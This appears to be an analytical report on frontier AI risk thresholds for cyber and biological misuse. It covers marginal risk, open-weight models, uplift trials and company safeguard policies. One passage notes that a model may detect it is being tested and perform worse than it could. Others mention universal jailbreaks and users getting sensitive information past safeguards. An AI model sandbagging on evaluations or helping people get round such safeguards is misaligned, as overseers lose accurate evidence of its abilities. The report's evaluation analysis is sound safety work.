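The defenders are right that safeguards achieve less when attackers can easily switch to another model, but that condition is narrow. It is most plausible when the other model is public, equally capable and just as easy to use, and when outsiders can test all of this. It is much less plausible for fraud, where giving more people access to a poorly protected model probably means more victims. A developer that wants to lower any safeguards because of a competitor's release should therefore have to publish its evidence first.

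### Models with downloadable weights

Marginal risk is most disputed for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and then remove their safeguards. If developers had to keep the absolute risk of such models very low, they might be unable to release any capable ones. Supporters of open release therefore tend to favour measuring marginal risk. SIIA, for example, urged NIST to follow a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that recommended a marginal risk framework for these models.

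*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already do easily with other tools. The paper recommends basing the level of scrutiny on how the model compares with the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. An open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only lighter measures. The paper acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with these baselines, and that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm may follow later.

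An open model's distance from the best closed model is a questionable guide to its misuse risk, because attackers can't use everything a closed model can do. Suppose the best closed model scores 10 on an invented scale of ability, but its safeguards limit most attackers to the equivalent of 5. An open model that scores 7 is well below the frontier, yet it raises what those attackers can do from 5 to 7. It is fairer to compare the open model with what attackers can get from closed models after trying to evade the safeguards, and with the best open model already available.

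Comparing a closed model with existing open models makes more sense when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the closed one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let developers use this reasoning for security measures, but it is less clear whether they can use it for safeguards against misuse.

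The baseline problem is also worse for open models because their release is permanent. An open model stays in the baseline for every later release, including releases of closed models. Raman and colleagues therefore reject approving each open model by comparing it with the previous one, a practice they call a "slippery slope".

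## Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

A tester can check whether a model is able to break into a practice network, but not whether it will add $50 million a year to ransomware losses. The developer therefore has to translate its limit on harm into something a model can or cannot do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* outlines a way to do this, which comes down to four steps once the limit exists:

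1. Write out the chain from actors to harm.
2. Estimate each factor in the chain twice, without the model and with it.
3. Find the increase over the baseline at which the risk reaches the limit.
4. Choose tests that show whether a model is close to causing that increase.

Developers have tended to skip the second step. In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to great harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model and defences may improve.

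### The invented example with a model

Suppose a developer estimates what would happen if it released a new model without safeguards. The figures in this example are invented, as are the baselines and limits they are based on.

| | Ransomware (invented) | Biological attack by a novice (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year with the model | 250 groups × 16 attempts = 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 8% | 0.4% |
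| Yearly risk with the model | 320 successes × $2 million = $640 million | 6 in 1,000 |
| Added to the baseline | $440 million | 5 in 1,000 |
| Limit on the addition | $50 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk at the limit, compared with the baseline | 1.25 times | 1.1 times |
| Share of the addition that safeguards must stop | About 89% | 98% |

None of the ransomware factors grows by more than 60%, but together they more than triple the losses (1.25 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 3.2). Small increases can therefore bring losses to the limit. If the model affected only the chance of success, ransomware losses would reach the limit when that chance rose from 5% to 6.25%. If it also raised the number of groups and their attempts, a rise of less than 8% in each of the three factors would be enough. For the biological attack, a rise of about 5% in both the number of attempts and their chance of success would be enough.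 A tester who measures only the chance of success has to allow for increases in the other factors.

### Published models of cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* was an early attempt to connect test scores to a risk model. This 2025 pilot described criminals attacking a large company and estimated their chance of succeeding at one step of the attack. It noted that this chance depends on whether the criminals can get access to the model's abilities and whether they succeed once they have access. The distinction is useful because most safeguards reduce the chance of getting access, while capability tests mainly provide evidence about the chance of success afterward.

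Murray and colleagues then modeled nine complete attacks. For the ransomware attack on a smaller firm, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The experts worked from two sets of hacking tasks, which the researchers had ranked by difficulty. For five tasks in each set, they assumed that a model could solve that task and all the easier ones, and then estimated a factor such as the number of criminal groups or the chance of getting into a network. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

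The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the task got harder. Some answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI made the criminals much less effective, and another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty.

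Questioning people this way takes weeks or months, so for the other eight attacks Murray and colleagues had a language model answer as five imaginary experts. They compared the two methods on the ransomware attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on whether it used human or simulated experts.

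Murray and colleagues combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values together to produce a range for the total risk. The human experts' range was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. This matters when the limit applies to expected losses, because an expected loss is a mean. A developer that compared the median with the limit might approve a model whose expected losses were well above it.

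Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right. But their method can also be used to set a capability threshold, by starting from a risk limit and finding the capability that would exceed it. Suppose experts judged that a model able to solve the third of five tasks would add $30 million a year to ransomware losses, and one able to solve the fourth would add $120 million. Under the invented $50 million limit, solving the fourth task would be the capability threshold, and a tester could check in an afternoon whether a model reaches it.

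Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive thresholds that all developers could share. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, would add about $68 billion a year. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of that added cost to bring it below $1 billion.

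Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. They chose the baseline losses for ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they left out any help that AI gives to defenders. Their firmest conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion, holds across the whole range for the baseline, but the 98.5% figure is much less certain.

Under the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose, a model crosses the line if it completes, even occasionally, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They chose this point because no model had managed it before 2026, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Not depending on these calculations makes the threshold easier to defend, but it also means that nobody has shown how much harm a model just below it would do.

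### Published models of biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the chance that one person, or a very small group, would deliberately start an epidemic. The model has six factors:

- how many people have a given level of training;
- what share of them could do the laboratory work;
- what share would avoid being stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
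- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposed a trial had found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and that a panel of experts had judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try than those who already had the skills. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

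Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first and may have stayed close to it, as Righetti notes, so their estimates support the model less than independent ones would. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain, with ranges covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

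A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The fivefold increase is close to Righetti's, although the events and the abilities differ.

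Both studies start from a test result and estimate the risk. A developer with a risk limit has to work backwards from the limit to a test result, and that result can be uncomfortably low. Righetti's estimated increase of 0.9 percentage points a year is 90 times the invented biological limit. If risk rose in proportion to the trial result, a model would reach the limit by helping about one more graduate in 900 succeed.

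Anterola and colleagues decided they could not yet set a common biological threshold. They wanted a test that covered the whole chain, that several organisations had accepted, and that the best models had not already mastered. No existing test met all three conditions.

### How errors multiply

An error in one factor can cause a proportionally larger error in the estimate of added risk. In the invented ransomware profile, the estimated chance of success with the model is 8%. If the true figure is 12%, yearly losses are $960 million, of which the model adds $760 million. The chance of success is 50% higher than estimated, but the added losses are 73% higher because the baseline of $200 million stays the same. If the criminals also make 24 attempts each instead of the 16 the developer expected, the model adds $1.24 billion, nearly three times the original estimate.

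| True chance of success per attempt (invented) | Added ransomware losses | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $120 million | 58% |
| 8% | $440 million | 89% |
| 12% | $760 million | 93% |

The required strength of the safeguards changes much less at the bottom of the table than at the top. It also changes little for the biological attack, where the estimated addition is 50 times the limit. If the true chance of success is half the estimate, safeguards must stop 95% of the addition, and if it is double, they must stop about 99%. So even a poor estimate is enough to show that a model that would far exceed the limit needs very strong safeguards.

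Errors can also be linked. If an AI model makes an attack easier, more people may attempt it, so a developer that underestimates how much easier the attack becomes will probably also underestimate how many more people will try. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' success in the laboratory rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share who would try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

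Assessors can also make mistakes in how they combine the steps. Multiplying the chances is correct when an attacker has to complete every step, but some steps can be completed in more than one way. Suppose a criminal can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by using a software flaw, and each method works 30% of the time. If the criminal can try both and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. An assessor who considers only one method will underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about stages of a biological attack that have several possible routes.

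They also argue that help with the early, informational stages of a biological attack may not raise the risk much while the practical stages remain very difficult. The absolute probability of an attack does stay low if any necessary stage almost always fails. But a model that raises the chance of completing one early stage from 50% to 55% still raises the chance of the whole attack by a tenth, which is the most the invented biological limit allows.

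### What a human trial can detect

The obvious way to measure uplift is a trial with two groups, only one of which has the model. The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. By a standard approximation, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

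| Success rate without the model | People per group to detect 1.1 times | 1.25 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,650,000 | 282,000 | 23,500 |
| 10% | 14,700 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 40% | 2,400 | 380 | 20 |

The first row uses the success rate from the invented biological profile. No one could run a trial with 3.3 million novices, and having people attempt the real task would be dangerous and unethical. The U.S. AI Safety Institute raises the same problem about realistic tests of misuse in general. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and make them easier so that a reasonable number of people succeed.

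Even then, the required sample sizes are far larger than any study has used. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such laboratory trial, with 153 participants who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. If 40% of people could do the task unaided, a trial able to detect a 1.1-fold uplift would need about 4,800 participants, 31 times as many. Other studies are smaller. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only computer-based tasks, had one group of 10 participants and another of 47.

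Hong and colleagues planned their trial around a large effect. They assumed that 18.8% of participants with ordinary internet access would complete the main sequence of tasks, and that 40.4% of those who also had AI models would. About 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was consistent with the models seriously hindering participants or more than doubling their success rate.

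An easier task would require fewer participants. If 90% of people succeed without the model, about 100 per group are enough to detect a 1.1-fold increase. But a step that nearly everyone can complete is not what prevents attacks, so developers would learn little about the risk. They can learn more from a small trial by also recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did. Developers then have to estimate how much partial progress raises the chance of a successful attack, which brings back some of the uncertainty the trial was meant to remove.

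The uplift measured in a trial may also be larger than the corresponding rise in risk, which would make the test less demanding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift. Interpolating from that forecast, we estimate that a 1.1-fold rise in risk would correspond to an uplift of perhaps 1.25 to 1.4 in the trial. If 10% of the comparison group succeeded, detecting an uplift of that size would still take between 1,000 and 2,500 people per group.

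A developer with a strict limit therefore cannot use a human trial to show that its model is within the limit. If a trial of 150 people finds "no significant difference", the true uplift could easily be a factor of 1.1, or even 2. A trial can still show that a model is over the limit. In the invented example, the model multiplies a novice's chance of success by four. For a task that 10% of people can do unaided, a trial with about 30 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of that size.

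If the limit is too strict for a trial to check, it makes more sense to keep it and look for other evidence that the model meets it than to choose a looser limit that a trial can check, such as a doubling of the risk. In the invented example, a doubling would allow an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer would be accepting ten times the limit it had judged acceptable, only because the smaller amount is hard to measure.

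### Tests that can only rule a capability out

Some tests are useful mainly when the model fails. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about a long laboratory project is very unlikely to provide much uplift to a novice attempting it, so the developer does not need to run a trial. But a correct set of answers does not prove that a novice would succeed with the model's help. OpenAI describes some of its own tests this way.

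Such tests are easy enough to run on every new model, and they work well for strict limits because they do not have to measure a small uplift. But once models improve so much that every new one passes, the tests are no longer informative, and the developer has to find a harder test or give up on ruling out the capability.

Failures are also reassuring only if the model has had enough attempts. A model that succeeds at a simulated attack one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and a criminal group might find that success rate good enough. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes.

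A few successes leave a lot of uncertainty too. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds in two attempts out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. They propose that a model should cross their threshold when the lower end of this range is above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once (about 0.25% for one success in ten), so a single success is enough to cross the threshold. That is reasonable for a dangerous ability, but it doesn't protect against a fluke.

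Under-elicitation, where testers fail to get a model's best performance, is a more serious problem because the result understates what attackers could do with the model. The testers may have written poor instructions, left out useful software or stopped too early. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds within the test's token limit might therefore succeed for an attacker who allows it more tokens. A model may also detect that it is in a test and perform worse than it could.

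Running the same test more often does not solve these problems. The tester needs to give the model good tools, try several ways of instructing it, switch off its refusals and allow at least as large a budget as the attacker in the threat profile would have. Repeating the test with increasing budgets is also useful. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the model's limit and should not claim to have ruled the capability out. Anterola and colleagues sensibly want the threshold to specify the budget and the surrounding software, since otherwise a developer could pass by running a weaker test.

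### Safety margins and unresolved cases

A developer can leave a safety margin in its risk estimate or in its capability threshold. To leave one in the estimate, it decides how many times too low the estimate could be and divides the limit by that number. If its ransomware estimate could be three times too low, it should accept an estimated addition of at most about $17 million, so that the true addition stays within the $50 million limit. Safeguards would then have to stop about 96% of the addition estimated without them, instead of 89%.

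Adding a safety margin works less well for the biological limit. If the risk estimate could be ten times too low, the developer should accept an added probability of at most 1 in 100,000, or 1.01 times the baseline. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the developer can't check whether a model stays within the stricter limit.

It is more practical to leave the margin in the capability threshold, by acting on an easier test than the one that would indicate unacceptable risk. If experts think the danger begins when a model can guide a novice through a whole project, the developer can require strong safeguards once the model can reliably solve problems from the hardest stage. The gap has to cover any capabilities the testers failed to elicit and any improvements users find after release, and it should also cover the progress the developer expects before the next round of tests. There is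 no formula for this, so the developer has to explain why it thinks the gap is wide enough.

Sometimes the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the rule-out tests can no longer show that it hasn't and a trial would be too small or too slow to settle the question. The cautious response is to treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did for GPT-5's biological abilities, although it said it had no definitive evidence. This also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because an unclear result from a weak test would not count as a pass.

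The drawback is that some harmless models will get strong safeguards, which can block legitimate work such as vaccine research. As the tests become too easy, every new model may count as crossing the threshold, which will then no longer distinguish between models. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Safeguards are easier to test than a small uplift, at least statistically. If 149 independent attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the safeguards stop more than 98% of such attempts. But stopping 98% of attempts doesn't necessarily stop 98% of the added risk, because attackers can keep trying and share what works. The tester therefore has to measure how often a determined person gets useful help after as many attempts as the threat profile allows.

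## Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added strong safeguards against biological weapons to a new model because they could not rule out that the model needed them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the industry had by then largely agreed on the core question of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

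### The thresholds compared

The four companies in the table now ask somewhat different questions. "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. They include filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | Agents | Safeguards required |
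|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a threat | Known | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security |
| OpenAI: Critical | Expert, or no human at all | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous threat, or completing the whole process alone | Novel; also regulated agents if the model works alone | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
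| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" to create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Known | ASL-3 or better |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Novel, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | At least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
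| Google: tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No distinction | Safeguards and a review of the residual risk |
| Google: critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No distinction | As above, plus a safety case and stronger security |
| Meta: outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Known, medium impact | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release |
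| Meta: outcome 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled group | Same | Equivalent to known high-impact agents | Same |
| Meta: outcome 3 | Highly skilled group with extensive resources | Same | Novel | Same |

Meta gives an unusually specific example of an adequate safeguard. On a set of test questions called BioTIER, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack the safeguards. A model could meet the 40% minimum while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the attacks, and an attacker can try more than once. Meta also promises that the model will consistently refuse when faced with the best known attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum.

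### Known and novel agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both have one threshold for helping novices with known agents and a higher one for novel agents, because the two threats differ in who could carry them out and how much harm they could do. A model that brings known agents within a novice's reach mainly increases the number of possible attackers, since far more people have a basic scientific education than have spent a career studying dangerous pathogens. A novel agent would probably still require a skilled team, so fewer people could attempt an attack, but each attack could do much more damage. OpenAI warns that such an attack could kill millions and that society has few safeguards available. Nobody will have prepared vaccines or treatments for a novel agent, though some may already exist for known ones.

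The higher threshold also requires a more capable model. A model can help a novice by explaining what any specialist knows, but to help an expert, it must contribute something beyond ordinary expertise. OpenAI's Critical threshold focuses on novel threats, but it also covers a model that could carry out the whole process for a regulated agent without human intervention. That seems right, because an attacker with such a model would need almost no skill.

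Anthropic added its higher threshold in March 2025 to cover models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. Anthropic now asks whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. This is clearer than a "substantial" boost to a state programme, but it would be difficult to test in a trial because a developer could hardly recruit enough of those specialists for a comparison group.

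Google has no separate threshold for novel agents, and its critical level covers only actors with low to medium resources. On a literal reading, a model that helped only a well-funded team of experts would not reach that level, however deadly the result. Meta covers such teams, but it doesn't apply stricter rules just because an agent is novel. Meta's top rating, "critical", depends on whether developing the model further would itself be dangerous, or whether releasing it would uniquely enable an attack that no safeguard could prevent.

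### Nuclear and radiological weapons

It is harder for a company to assess whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI points out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Because of these physical barriers, information from a model would be less useful to a novice. Testing is also difficult, because a company without access to classified information may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct.

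OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, with no capability threshold. If it found that a model could help with them, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons, as do Meta's. Google still applies the same thresholds to all four types.

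OpenAI's reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and don't require a working nuclear device. A company that omits nuclear or radiological weapons from its voluntary policy may still have to address them under California's SB 53.

### The first precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it called a precaution. The company said the model had improved so much on its tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training.

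Part of the evidence came from a small trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the decision. But a good plan is only one step towards a weapon, and with so few people, one or two unusually able participants could have changed the result. Still, the Future of Life Institute found no such trial at the other six companies it examined.

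OpenAI made a similar decision later in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The company said in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It later did the same for GPT-5.

For Anthropic, "cannot rule out" was enough partly because of its own policy. Since October 2024, the policy had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model.

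Adding unnecessary protections would also have done far less harm than leaving out necessary ones. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures narrowly at weapons, so applying them to a harmless model would mainly have caused some unnecessary refusals, while releasing a dangerous model without them could have contributed to mass deaths. Waiting for better evidence would have delayed Claude Opus 4 by about nine months, since the first large laboratory trial began in June 2025 and its results came out the following February.

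Anthropic was less cautious about theft by its own staff. In the same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger was many users getting access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting past the safeguards that works for many requests. The argument is reasonable for misuse by novices, although a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unprotected model.

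### What the trials found

Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet.

| | Hong and colleagues | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds |
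| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Comparison group | Internet without language models | Internet without language models |
| Assignment | Random | Random for the 47; the 10 alternated between having models and not |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the main sequence with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
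| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory tasks represented stages in producing a virus. Participants had to work out which materials and methods to use without human guidance. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, was one of two funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan for analysing the results before they learned who had been in which group.

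Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the internet group finished the sequence, so the main result is based on very few successes. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%, overestimating both how well participants would do and how much the models would help them.

Other results were more favourable to the models. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions, but this comparison is weaker because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

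After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it gives a better idea of the likely effect than the main result, which could have reversed if two more people in the AI group had finished.

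In the computer-based study, novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, so the result does not show that the novices had acquired general expertise. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so this finding is a poor guide to how well Anthropic's new protections worked.

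### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overestimate how much models help in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* instead emphasises that more people can now get the rare knowledge needed to attempt harmful misuse. These conclusions can both be true, because a novice may give a much better written answer with a model's help and still fail to carry out the procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

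One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. One success doesn't establish how many people would fail, and experience with explosives may not carry over to biology, but the case does show that a lack of formal training won't stop everyone.

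The laboratory results give Brent and McKelvey some support. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Participants with AI struggled with a task that required more analysis, partly because the models often gave them incorrect information. Better models could correct those errors without a new way to teach manual skills. The trial's modest result is therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

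Both studies also suggest that novices didn't use the models as effectively as they could have. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than with a novice. In the laboratory study, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. If future models offer more help without being asked, users' poor questions may matter less.

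The choice of participants matters too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern people with similar training. Half of the laboratory participants studied biological subjects, but 18% came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the benefit from AI, although they could check this for only one task and few participants had much experience.

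A developer applying a threshold should consider both results. Written tests are useful evidence of a model's help with planning and troubleshooting, while laboratory trials show how much of that help carries over to work with real equipment. Neither study covered obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or releasing an agent.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it began publishing in February 2026, cover safeguards as well as capabilities. In one, Anthropic assesses novel weapons separately from known ones and reviews the evidence on how easily people can find universal jailbreaks and how the company fixes them.

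The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms its contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The direct risk was probably small. If one person in a million would attempt a biological attack in a given year, a group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including such a person, who would still have to succeed. But the gap began when Anthropic first introduced the filters and lasted eleven months. Even filters that perform well in tests cannot stop anyone on a platform where they aren't running. Developers therefore need to check which users and products their safeguards cover, as well as how hard the safeguards are to get past. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra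 System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could aid weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

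These users were researchers, so they resemble the experts in the higher thresholds more than the novices in the lower ones. The cases show how hard the higher thresholds will be to enforce, because an expert's requests may look much like those of someone developing a vaccine, whereas a novice asking how to make a weapon is fairly easy to recognise. The cases don't show that experts are the greater danger, since a company can count only the misuse it detects.

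### How far the wording settles a case

The thresholds' wording is clear enough for extreme cases. A model that can't answer basic biology questions doesn't "significantly help" anyone make a weapon, and one that reliably guides novices through the whole process does. Most models that companies have had to judge fall between these extremes.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Righetti's model of bioterrorism assumes about 8.9 million science graduates. Enabling an extra 0.01% of them would add about 900 people to the 89,000 who already have the skills, an increase of 1%, while enabling all of them would multiply the number by about 100. The invented biological limit corresponds to roughly 0.1%, but OpenAI's wording, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", could describe any of these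 cases.

"Significant" is especially confusing because it has two meanings. Hong and colleagues report no significant difference, meaning that chance could explain the difference they saw. When Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help", it means help large enough to matter. A very large trial could find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

The laboratory trial estimated a 1.4-fold increase, a benefit that Hong and colleagues call modest, so a developer could reasonably say that it didn't meet a threshold worded as "significant" or "substantial" uplift. Yet if a model raised the invented novice's chance of success by the same factor, it would add 4 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, four times the limit. Google's critical level might also cover an increase of this size, since the definition requires additional expected harm at severe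 scale but doesn't say how large the uplift must be.

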